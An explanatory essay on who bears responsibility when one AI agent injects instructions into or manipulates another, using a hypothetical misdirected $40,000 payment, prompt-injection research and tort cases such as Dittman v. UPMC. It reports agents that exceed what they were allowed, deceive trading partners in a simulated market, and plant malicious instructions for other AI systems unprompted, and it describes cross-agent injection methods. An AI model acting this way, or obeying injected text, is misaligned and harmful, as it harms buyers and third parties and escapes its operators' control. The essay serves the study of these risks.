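# Responsibility when one AI agent manipulates or injects instructions into another

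## How one AI agent can hijack another, and who might answer for it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions using tools such as email, payments or code execution. Companies have begun to let these agents deal with one another. For example, a buyer's purchasing agent can ask a seller's agent for a price and then place the order itself. An agent that reads another agent's text can follow instructions hidden in it, and somebody may lose money or data as a result. It is not yet settled who is responsible for such harm. The candidates include whoever runs the agent that sent the instructions, the company that built the agent that followed them, and the business that gave that agent access to a bank account.

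In a hypothetical purchase, a buyer's purchasing agent asks a seller's agent for a quotation for machine parts. The quotation contains prices, delivery dates and an instruction to pay at once into a particular account. The purchasing agent follows the instruction and transfers $40,000, but the account is the wrong one and nobody can get the money back. The seller's agent is the upstream agent, whose output carries the harmful text, and the purchasing agent is the downstream agent, which reads that output and acts on it.

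Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system that is powered by a language model and can plan and act towards a goal over many steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its situation from one turn to the next and changes its surroundings by using tools or communicating with other agents. On that definition, sending a message to another agent is an action that affects the world, much as making a payment is.

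### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the seller's quotation as a single sequence of text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from that whole sequence, including whatever it has written so far. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed that flaw by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database can never treat a form entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix.

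Developers do label which parts of the sequence come from the user and which from a tool, such as a web page or a file, and they train the model to rank these sources. The model should treat text from a tool as information, never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers on that activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". Those passages scored 83% with all labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, so the model was going by how the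 text sounded.

That detailed case used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found the same pattern in other models. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

Agents do not obey every injected command. All but one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested as agents fell for plain injected commands in at most 2% of trials. The researchers attribute this to models having learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking, which would explain why better-disguised text still gets through. OpenAI has conceded a similar limit in its own browser agent, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

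### Direct, indirect and cross-agent injection

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the culprit as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model through the content of the conversation. (Security researchers also count attacks that users themselves type in.)

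In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's input box. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview. Cross-agent prompt injection reaches the downstream agent through another agent's output.

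Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, treat injection between agents as a separate category because filters usually inspect what enters a system from outside, not the messages its agents exchange. They built a group of six agents that analyse financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, 50 times each. Direct injection worked 19% of the time, indirect injection through tools 43% and injection from agent to agent 31%. These figures are on the high side, since the researchers ran every attack on three models and reported the worst result, and the models date from 2024.

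Cryptographic signatures on the agents' messages cut the 31% to 2.8%, but they would help the buyer less in the quotation case. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so a bad quotation written by the seller's own agent would still carry a genuine signature. Paul and Nandy assume an attacker who can feed content to the agents but does not control any of them. Their assumption does not cover a dishonest seller.

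Securing every agent separately may not be enough either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a test with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. A second agent fetched the details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to send them to an outside address, and a third handled the sending. The first two agents kept exactly to their plans, but the third drew up a different plan than it would have without the planted text. The group was insecure even though each agent met the security standard applied to it, which makes it hard to settle responsibility by looking for a single defective component.

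To the buyer, a cross-agent injection looks much like an indirect one, since in both, bad text arrives in a document. But while a CV has only an author behind it, a quotation from an agent involves one company that trained the model, another that built the agent and a third that deployed it, and any of them might have prevented the harm.

### Manipulation without an instruction

An injection gives an agent a false instruction, but agents can also go wrong without any hidden command, because someone lies to them, argues with them or pressures them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such statements will avoid being deceived by false ones, but it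 will also fail to pay refunds that were approved.

They use this to argue informally that, for any action a defence blocks, an attacker can describe circumstances in which the action would be right, and the agent often can't check. A rule strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop some honest people. Software that scans for injections does not help much. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two of Meta's detectors over 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

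In practice, manipulation and prompt injection overlap. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Some businesses' descriptions included invented awards or customer reviews, and others included scare stories about competitors. The researchers tested prompt injection separately, but their stronger version combined a fake emergency order with lies about rivals' hygiene and criminal investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to these attacks. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used injection, and the small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the security term for tricking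 people.

The distinction still bears on blame. A purchasing agent that takes orders from a seller has misjudged who may instruct it, a mistake a new clerk would rarely make. Human clerks do sometimes make the other mistake, believing a plausible but false notice that the seller has changed banks. One could reasonably expect more of a developer in the first case than in the second, though someone who thinks agents should never act on unverified bank details will see little difference.

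### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that mistakenly uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would store optional debugging notes. University of Texas lecture slides with the same title describe what went wrong. The compiler also had permission to write to the company's billing file, where it recorded each user's consumption. Ordinary users didn't have that permission, but one of them named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills.

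The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not track whose it was using. The purchasing agent is in the same position. It has the right to move the buyer's money, which the seller does not. When it mistakes the seller's text for an instruction, it uses the buyer's authority to do what the seller wants.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what the agent can do, so that a successful trick does little damage. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. OpenAI makes a similar argument using the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer caps refunds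 in software, where persuading the worker can't raise the limit.

For the buyer, that would mean a fixed check that holds any payment to a new account until a person approves it. Such a check would have stopped the $40,000 payment whatever the quotation contained. But limits of this kind also make an agent less useful. Taken literally, the Willison and Bista rule would leave a purchasing agent that has just read a quotation with only the seller's privileges and unable to pay anybody, which defeats the purpose of having one. A large part of any dispute over whether a developer was careless is how much usefulness the developer must give up for safety.

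### Who is involved

Each of the two agents has a model maker, a developer and a deployer behind it.

| Party | Seller's side (upstream) | Buyer's side (downstream) |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained the model that wrote the quotation | Trained the model that read it, including its resistance to injection |
| Developer | Built the seller's agent: its instructions, tools and permissions | Built the purchasing agent, and chose whether new accounts trigger a check |
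| Deployer | The seller, which set the agent's sales goals and its access | The buyer, which connected the agent to its bank account |

These may be fewer than six companies, since one model maker could have supplied both sides and either business could have built its own agent. An outside attacker may also be involved and may never be identified. The victim in this example is the buyer, which is also the downstream deployer, so its carelessness in granting access counts against it. In other cases the victim is someone outside the arrangement, such as a customer whose records an agent gives away.

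The table omits the agents themselves. They have no assets to pay anyone with, and Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. When an agent in their laboratory did serious damage at the request of someone other than its owner, they listed who might be at fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the software framework and the provider of the model. They did not choose among them. They point out that psychologists ask how people actually assign blame, philosophers ask how people should assign it, and lawyers ask how to decide a case and with what consequences.

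Responsibility can mean moral blame, legal liability or a duty to repair. Someone is morally to blame if they deserve criticism, given what they knew and could have done. They are legally liable if a court can order them to pay. A duty to repair is an obligation to put things right by returning money, fixing the security flaw or warning other customers. It can come from a contract or simply from being the only one able to do it.

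Blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to repair can easily fall on different parties. The purchasing agent's developer might have taken every precaution known at the time and deserve no blame, yet still owe compensation under a law that doesn't require proof of carelessness. It would also have a duty to repair the agent, since nobody else can. An anonymous thief deserves most of the blame but will probably pay nothing. This explains much of the interest in the other parties, since the buyer needs someone who can be identified and can pay if it is to recover its $40,000.

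### Three ways the instruction could have got there

The quotation and the payment stay the same in all three variants below. Only the origin of the instruction changes.

**(a) The seller's staff planted it.** Employees wrote the instruction into the material the seller's agent uses to prepare quotations, and they are answerable for it. The agent only passed the instruction on.

**(b) An outsider had hijacked the seller's agent.** A thief planted an instruction in something the seller's agent read, and the agent passed it on to the purchasing agent. The seller meant no harm and may have lost a customer. Both agents were manipulated, so the developer of the seller's agent can offer any excuse that the purchasing agent's developer offers. Real hijackings include cases inside Google's and ServiceNow's systems, and an agent called Hackerbot-claw has attacked other people's agents.

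**(c) The seller's agent devised it.** The agent had a sales goal to meet and worked out that an instruction to pay immediately would get the buyer's agent to skip its usual checks. It wrote one and gave a wrong account number, though no human intended any of this.

Researchers have seen agents behave in ways close to variant (c). *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for users. Under ordinary instructions, without being told to cheat, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. All five did so more often when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. These agents wronged their trading partners in pursuit of a sale, though not by injection.

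An *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests from July 2026 in which agents worked on a hacking exercise with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to place malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up and carry them out, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm and urges caution in interpreting the episode, because the testers had switched off the developers' safety filters and had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that they looked impossible by legitimate means. Still, the agent came up with prompt injection by itself as a means to a goal, which is the part of variant (c) that readers might have doubted most.

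All three variants raise two questions about responsibility. The first is whether the upstream manipulation relieves the downstream developer of responsibility. The developer can argue that someone else's trick caused the loss, and that no one knows how to make a model immune. The buyer can reply that everyone in the industry knew such tricks would come, and that a simple limit on payments would have contained this one. The second question is whether the downstream agent's act relieves those behind the upstream agent. They can argue that they only sent a document, and that a properly built agent would have ignored the line about the account. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, has a doctrine for this kind of argument. A superseding cause is a later act or event that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability.

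The answers can differ. If neither side is relieved of responsibility, they may have to share the loss, but if both are, the buyer bears the $40,000 alone, even in variant (b), where two companies' agents failed one after the other.

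## Intervening acts in tort law: the data breach case Dittman v. UPMC

Suppose the buyer in the quotation case sues the developer of its purchasing agent for negligence. The buyer has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused the $40,000 loss through that carelessness. Courts in the United States and Britain require proof of both factual cause and proximate cause. The developer's claim that someone else's trick was to blame falls under proximate cause.

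### Factual and proximate cause

Under the "but-for" test, something is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The purchasing agent would not have paid the wrong account without the instruction in the seller's quotation. If the developer had included a check on new accounts, a person would have had the chance to stop the payment. So the seller's text and the developer's design are both factual causes. The legal philosopher Michael Moore explains in *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that where several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it.

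It can be hard to prove what would have happened otherwise. Moore gives the example of a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tug. A crewman later falls overboard and drowns, but perhaps nobody would have thrown the life preserver in time, or far enough. A buyer who accuses the model maker of training its model badly has a similar problem, because well-trained models also follow some injected instructions. Unlike the crewman's family, the buyer can run a test, giving the same quotation to a better-trained model a thousand times and counting how often that model pays. A complaint about the missing payment check is easier to prove, since a fixed rule would have held the payment every time, though the person reviewing it might still have approved it.

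The but-for test alone would make people liable for too much. If a railway carelessly delays a train and a flood hits it much later and further down the line, the delay is a factual cause of the damage, yet it would be odd to make the railway pay for that damage. Proximate cause is the extra requirement that excludes such cases. Courts have explained it in many ways, for instance that the cause must be direct, that the harm must be foreseeable, or that the cause must not lead to the harm in a freakish way. Moore points out that people treat these phrases as synonyms, and that the decided cases show they are not.

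Many disputes about proximate cause concern an intervening act, meaning something another person does between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Only some intervening acts end the defendant's liability. These are called superseding causes, and there are two main accounts of how to recognise them.

### Moore's conditions for a break in the chain

Moore drew his conditions from the decisions of British, Commonwealth and American courts in both tort and criminal law. On his account a later person's act relieves an earlier wrongdoer only if that later person:

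- acts after the earlier wrongdoer, and so is not a joint cause of the harm;
- does something causally significant for the harm;
- acts independently of any motive that the earlier wrongdoer supplied;
- is highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm, sometimes means being reckless about it, and never means mere carelessness;
- acts voluntarily in a narrow sense that rules out reflexes, sleepwalking and hypnosis;
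- is free of coercion by threats, natural necessity or legal duty;
- is a responsible agent, so not very young, insane or very drunk.

The conditions draw heavily on Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which set out to describe the ordinary person's idea of a cause. Any event depends on countless factors, but Hart and Honoré thought that only two kinds count as causes: free, informed, voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences. They treated the rest as background. On their view, if one person's voluntary act follows another's, the later act is the cause and the earlier one becomes part of the background. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes their formula that the "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention of a second person, who means to exploit the situation, normally relieves the first of responsibility.

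The formula appeals to a belief that adults are responsible for their own actions. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* shows that it does not fit all the cases. For example, a police officer shot at a suspect who was using a hostage as a shield, and killed the hostage. The officer acted freely enough to be liable for negligence in a civil court, yet the criminal courts did not treat the shot as breaking the causal chain from the suspect to the death. Moore's longer list fits this case better because the officer was only negligent, and negligence is not culpable enough to break the chain.

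### The scope-of-risk rule

American judges often start with the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which courts may adopt. Chief Justice Kavanagh (1972), in *Johnston v. Harris*, quotes the relevant sections of the Second Restatement. Under section 448, a crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant realised or should have realised that somebody might take it. Under section 449, if the defendant's conduct was careless because another person was likely to act in a certain way, the defendant stays liable when that person does so, whether the act is "innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal".

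In *Johnston v. Harris*, an elderly tenant in Detroit was reaching for the front door of his building one evening when a young man who had been waiting in the dim, unlocked vestibule hit and robbed him. The tenant argued that in a high-crime district, a landlord who leaves a door unlocked and a hallway dark has in effect set a trap. The lower courts had found no proximate cause. Kavanagh thought they had read the case too narrowly and that sections 448 and 449 governed it.

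The Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm states the idea more generally. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, when another person's act or a force of nature also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable for the harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter of an open-access casebook, notes that the Third Restatement drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results as sections 448 and 449.

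The rule limits liability as well as extending it. Moore describes someone who carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. The can does not explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death. Dropping the can was careless because it might have exploded, so under this rule the death falls outside the scope of the risk.

### Where the two conflict, and how courts choose

The two accounts disagree about deliberate wrongdoers. Moore gives the example of a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual doctrine of intervening causes, the bomber did not legally cause the death, but under a scope-of-risk rule he did, because death in the explosion is exactly what he foresaw. Moore considers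 this result a flaw in the rule, which ignores how the harm came about.

However, the result depends on how one describes the risk. The relit fuse falls within the risk that "someone will die if this bomb goes off", but not within the narrower risk that "someone will die when my fuse burns down". This ambiguity mostly disappears when the careless act is a failure of security, because the only reason to lock a door is that someone else may come through it. If a burglar's entry counted as a superseding cause, nobody would ever be liable for failing to install a lock.

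In the Colorado case *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC*, Jose Garcia tried to help a taxi driver who was being punched by a drunken passenger, Curt Glinton. Glinton beat Garcia, took the cab and ran him over with it. Garcia sued the cab company, which had not fitted a partition or interior cameras, and a jury awarded him $1,605,000, assigning 45% of the fault to the company and 55% to Glinton. An intermediate court accepted that the company was liable for the beating but ruled that the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon were superseding causes. Justice Hood (2023) restored the jury's verdict.

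Hood relied on foreseeability. A defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury or how it came about, as long as some injury was likely, and a foreseeable crime does not end liability. An intervening cause ends liability only if it is fully independent of the original carelessness and was not set in motion by it. He added that the foreseeability test is consistent with the Third Restatement's risk standard, so Colorado did not have to choose between them. The jury should decide the question unless reasonable people could reach only one answer.

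Glinton would have satisfied most of Moore's conditions, and perhaps all of them, depending on how drunk he was. The company still bore 45% of the fault. Moore's list fairly describes a broad tendency across tort and criminal law, but in negligence cases about missing protections, American courts have a well-established way to hold defendants liable even when its conditions are met. Defendants still contest liability, and Robertson notes in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* that they typically argue both that they had no duty to protect anyone from a criminal and that the crime was a superseding cause. They benefit from a common instinct that the mugger should pay, rather than someone who was merely negligent.

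### Dittman v. UPMC

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) used both arguments as the defendant in *Dittman v. UPMC*, decided by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in 2018. UPMC required its staff to provide their Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details as a condition of employment, and stored them on an internet-connected system. According to the complaint, thieves took the records of all 62,000 current and former employees, and criminals used them to file false tax returns in the employees' names. Seven employees sued in 2014 on behalf of the rest, alleging that UPMC had not encrypted the data properly and had inadequate firewalls and log-in controls.

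UPMC replied that it had merely held the data, as every employer does, and that the criminals had created the danger. It argued that a crime by a third party was a superseding cause, and did not become foreseeable just because somebody could have speculated that it might happen. It also pointed out that the employees had lost only money. Under the "economic loss doctrine", a person who has suffered no injury or property damage often cannot sue in negligence. The trial court dismissed the negligence claim in 2015, and an appeal court agreed in 2017.

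The Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned both decisions. It held that UPMC had created a risk by collecting and storing the data, so the ordinary duty of reasonable care applied. The court saw no need for a new duty specific to data breaches. To address the criminals' role, it applied section 448 and an earlier Pennsylvania case in which a dilapidated property caught fire and damaged the house next door. The court in that case had reasoned that the state of the property invited others to do wrong. Similarly, a cybercriminal might well take advantage of weaknesses in UPMC's system, so the breach was "within the scope of the risk created by" UPMC. The court relied on the exception in section 448 and did not cite section 449, but its reasoning comes very close to section 449.

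The court rejected the economic loss argument because UPMC's duty existed independently of any contract, so the employees could sue in negligence for purely financial losses. If a duty exists only because of a contract between the parties, the injured party must sue under the contract. Chief Justice Saylor (2018), in *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*, dissented in part but agreed that the lower courts should not have dismissed the negligence claim.

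*Dittman* was decided at an early stage, when a court must accept the complaint's allegations as true, and the judges sent the case back for further proceedings. They considered the criminals' acts when deciding whether UPMC owed a duty, so the employees still had to prove that UPMC had been careless and that its carelessness had caused their losses. No court ever ruled on those two issues. UPMC settled for $2.65 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *UPMC Finalizes $2.65 Million Settlement For 2014 Employee Data Breach*. That is a little over $40 for each of the 62,000 employees, before any legal costs.

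The hacker, Justin Sean Johnson, received seven years in prison. The IRS's *Judge sentences Michigan man to seven years in prison for hacking UPMC* (2021) explains that he sold the records online and that his customers then filed hundreds of false tax returns. Two sets of criminals therefore came between UPMC's security and the employees' losses. The Pennsylvania judges' reasoning covered only the breach, so someone could still argue that the tax fraud was a separate intervening act. That argument would be weak because people steal Social Security numbers in order to commit fraud, but longer chains of AI agents will contain steps that are harder to predict.

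### Courts that refused a duty

A developer of AI agents would want to revive much of the reasoning in the 2017 appeal decision that *Dittman* overturned. Judge Olson held for the majority that UPMC owed its employees no duty to prevent third parties from stealing their data. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, Olson's court thought it unnecessary to make employers spend heavily on security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether" and employers had their own reasons to protect data. The trial judge had worried about hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and had found no accepted standard of reasonable care for protecting data.

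Much the same can be said about prompt injection. No complete defence exists, and there is still little agreement on what a careful developer does. Judge Musmanno, dissenting in 2017, answered that a duty of care does not have to prevent every harm. Doctors, for example, owe a duty to patients they cannot cure. The lack of a perfect defence is a good reason not to hold a developer liable for every successful injection, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a cheap precaution that would have contained the damage.

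An Illinois appeal court declined to recognise such a duty in *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court describes in a footnote. The school system had disclosed the personal information of more than 1,700 former employees in a mailing sent to each of them. The employees lost on the question of duty even though no hacker was involved. The Illinois legislature had required organisations only to notify people of such disclosures, and the judges did not think it was their role to add more. UPMC told the Pennsylvania judges that most jurisdictions dealing with data breaches had dismissed negligence claims for purely financial loss. Where courts take that view, the purchasing agent's developer could win without mentioning the seller's trick.

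### Corr v IBC Vehicles: an act that was not a free choice

The cases so far concern criminals who knew what they were doing. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the act of a man whose judgment had been impaired by the defendant's own wrong. Malfunctioning machinery at work had severely injured Mr Corr's head. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, and killed himself six years after the accident. His widow sued his employer for her financial losses. The employer accepted responsibility for the accident but argued that the suicide was Mr Corr's own act.

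The Lords rejected the argument. Lord Bingham said that the suicide was "not a voluntary, informed decision" but the response of a man whose illness had damaged his capacity to make reasoned judgments, and that the employer's wrong had caused the illness. According to i-law, a legal publisher's database, the underlying principle is that it is unfair to hold a wrongdoer liable for an independent cause for which he was not responsible. An adult's informed decision about his own future is normally such a cause, but Mr Corr's decision was not an informed one.

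Oliphant (2008), in *Corr v IBC [2008] UKHL 13*, reported that Lord Scott would have cut the damages by 20% for Mr Corr's own part in his death, while the other four judges made no deduction. In one judge's opinion, then, an act that does not break the chain of causation can still reduce what the defendant owes.

### Applying the conditions to hijacked agents

The quotation case raises the issue twice. The seller's staff exploited the earlier carelessness of the purchasing agent's developer, and the purchasing agent then followed the instruction the staff had planted. The table applies Moore's conditions to each of these later acts, using variant (a), in which the staff acted on purpose.

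| Moore's condition | Seller's staff, acting after the developer's carelessness | Purchasing agent, acting after the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Acts later | Yes, if they wrote the instruction after the agent's release | Yes |
| Causally significant | Yes | Yes, it made the payment |
| Motive of its own | Yes, they wanted the money | No, the injection supplied the aim |
| Highly culpable | Yes, they intended the theft | No, the law has no way to treat software as culpable |
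| Voluntary | Yes | Doubtful, since the condition assumes a human will |
| Uncoerced | Yes | Probably, though some injections include fake emergencies |
| Responsible agent | Yes | No |

### The careless developer and the later manipulator

Under Moore's conditions, the act of the seller's staff relieves the developer of all responsibility. A scope-of-risk rule leads to the opposite conclusion. A payment agent without a check on new accounts is dangerous because somebody may manipulate it into paying a thief, and that is what happened. A court that followed *Dittman* would be unlikely to excuse the developer on the ground that the staff intervened. The developer's position is in one way weaker than UPMC's, because UPMC could argue that it had merely kept files, whereas the developer built a product to read strangers' text and move money.

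The condition about timing is awkward for agents. An attacker can leave an instruction on a web page months before anyone builds the agent that will read it. The attacker would then have acted first, and on a literal reading there would be no intervening act at all, so the developer would stay liable under Moore's conditions too. If the attacker had posted the same text a day after the agent's release, the developer would go free. It is hard to see why that should matter to anyone, and this counts in favour of the scope-of-risk rule. (A developer that runs the agent as a continuing service is arguably careless afresh every day, which would make the dates even less useful.)

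The buyer's contract with the developer is likely to be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than the seller's crime. The employees in *Dittman* could rely on a duty that existed apart from any agreement. A business that buys or rents a purchasing agent has signed terms with the developer that may well say who bears losses from fraud. Under Pennsylvania's approach to financial loss, the buyer would have to sue under the contract unless it could show that the developer also owed it a duty independent of the contract. Someone who never dealt with the developer, such as a customer whose bank details a hijacked agent gives away, is in a position closer to that of the UPMC employees and could have a better negligence claim than the developer's own client.

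Foreseeability also changes as incidents accumulate. In 2017 Olson's court ruled against the UPMC employees partly because they had not alleged any specific threat to UPMC. Judge Stabile, who agreed with the result, thought the balance might shift in employees' favour as electronic storage spread. Less than two years later, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found for the employees without requiring a specific threat. Something similar will probably happen with agents, because every published hijacking makes it harder for the next developer to argue that nobody could have expected one. OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved would count against any developer who claimed to be surprised by an injection. A developer that released an agent before such attacks were well known has a better argument, though it weakens if the company kept the agent running unchanged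 afterwards.

Developers could still win some cases. Moore criticises the foreseeability test as redundant. If a defendant was careless because it should have foreseen a harm, a court gains little by then asking whether the harm was foreseeable. This suggests that once the buyer has proved that leaving out the payment check was careless, the developer gets little help from calling the injection a superseding cause. Its better defence is that leaving the check out was reasonable because the buyer wanted an agent that could pay new suppliers without asking, or that the developer offered the check and the buyer turned it off.

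### The manipulator and the agent that obeys

The seller's staff have a much weaker argument when they blame the purchasing agent. The agent's compliance fails at least three of Moore's conditions, because it had no motive of its own for paying that account, nobody can treat it as culpable, and it is not a responsible agent in law. The exclusion of hypnosis from voluntary acts also seems to fit, though hypnosis bypasses a person's will and it is not clear that a purchasing agent has one. For similar reasons, criminal law often treats a person who uses an unwitting helper as having committed the crime himself, a doctrine called innocent agency.

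*Corr* supports the same result, within limits. Mr Corr's employer could not escape liability by relying on an act that its own wrong had produced, and the injection likewise produced the payment. But the Lords were considering a man who had been capable of free choice before the accident, a status the purchasing agent never had. The comparison is closer if a human clerk at the buyer's office approved the payment after reading the agent's misleading summary. The clerk acted voluntarily but was badly informed, and the people responsible for the bad information can hardly rely on the clerk's decision.

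An English murder case goes further in this direction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* recounts how a man named Field won an older victim's affection, knew he would inherit from him, and encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky in the hope that it would kill him. The victim knew what he was drinking, but the trial judge told the jury that his decision would count as informed only if he knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The article criticizes this reasoning as strained, because Field's intention did not make the whisky any stronger. If the court's reasoning is right, though, an agent or clerk who understands every word of a quotation is still uninformed without knowing its purpose.

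The encyclopedia article *Intervening Cause* distinguishes independent intervening causes from dependent ones, which the defendant's own conduct sets in motion. A dependent cause relieves the defendant only if it is extraordinary, as when a man pokes a colleague in the chest during a friendly chat and the colleague jumps out of a window. Most of the models in the role-confusion experiments obeyed plain injected commands in at most 2% of trials, so the seller could argue that obedience is extraordinary too. This argument should fail for someone who planted the instruction on purpose. A thief whose trick rarely works is still responsible when it succeeds, and Moore records an old maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it.

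In variant (b), where a thief hijacked the seller's agent, the maxim applies to the thief but not to the seller, which was at most careless. The seller should not escape liability by arguing that the purchasing agent's developer was careless too, since negligence alone never satisfies Moore's condition on culpability. If both companies were careless, each would probably remain liable alongside the thief. The seller's liability would depend on whether it should have foreseen that a hijacked sales agent would pass bad instructions to customers, and whether it owed them a duty to prevent that.

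### When no human intended the manipulation

In variant (c) the seller's agent generates the instruction itself to close a sale. Moore's conditions describe human actors, and here no human chose to do wrong after the developer's carelessness. The purchasing agent's developer therefore loses its strongest argument from variant (a). Oddly, this makes the developer liable if a machine wrote the instruction but not if a thief did. The difference makes more sense if the doctrine is meant to pass responsibility to a later wrongdoer, since variant (c) has no such person.

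The developer could still argue that the seller's agent was like a natural event. Moore reports that freakishly large natural events, such as a storm of unheard-of violence, and freakish coincidences can also be superseding causes. An AI agent that invented an injection unprompted might have qualified some years ago. It is difficult to call such an act freakish now, because an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026 tried to plant instructions for other AI systems without anyone telling it to deceive.

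The Restatement rules are a little easier to apply to variant (c). Section 449 applies to innocent acts as well as criminal ones, but it refers to the act of "a third person", which an AI agent is not. Section 34 avoids this problem because it covers both forces of nature and independent acts, so a court would not need to decide which of them an AI agent's message resembles. The outcome depends on how one describes the risk that made the developer careless. Variant (c) might fall outside the risk that thieves would write false instructions, but it falls within the risk that the purchasing agent would treat a supplier's text as an order. The second, broader description seems better because the missing check would have stopped the payment regardless of who or what wrote the text.

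Those behind the seller's agent also cannot point to the purchasing agent's obedience as a free human choice. But the maxim about intended harm does not apply to them, so they have a stronger argument than the thief did that the obedience was extraordinary. The buyer would also have to show that they had been careless, for example by setting aggressive sales targets and never testing what the agent wrote to customers. That may be difficult. If a court finds that the people on both sides took reasonable care, the buyer cannot recover in negligence and would have to rely on its contracts. The EU's product liability rules do not require proof of carelessness, but they would not help the buyer because they compensate individuals, not businesses.

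## Manipulated people in philosophy: when manipulation lessens blame

The developer of the purchasing agent may also make a moral argument. People often excuse someone for an act that another person manipulated them into. A thief manipulated the agent, so perhaps nobody on the buyer's side deserves blame. Philosophers have argued about manipulated people for decades, mainly because of what such cases might show about free will. Their work also helps explain why manipulation excuses a person, and therefore who can claim the excuse.

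### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom has been developing the best-known argument of this kind since 1995. He tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each story Plum thinks about what to do, acts on a desire he could have resisted, and approves of what he wants. Many philosophers regard conditions like these as enough for responsibility. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

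- In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. In a later version, which the think tank IEET summarises, they press a button just before he starts to reason about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and they know that he will decide to kill White as a result. He would not have killed her otherwise.
- In Case 2, the neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since.
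- In Case 3, there are no neuroscientists. Plum grew up in a community that encouraged selfish reasoning.
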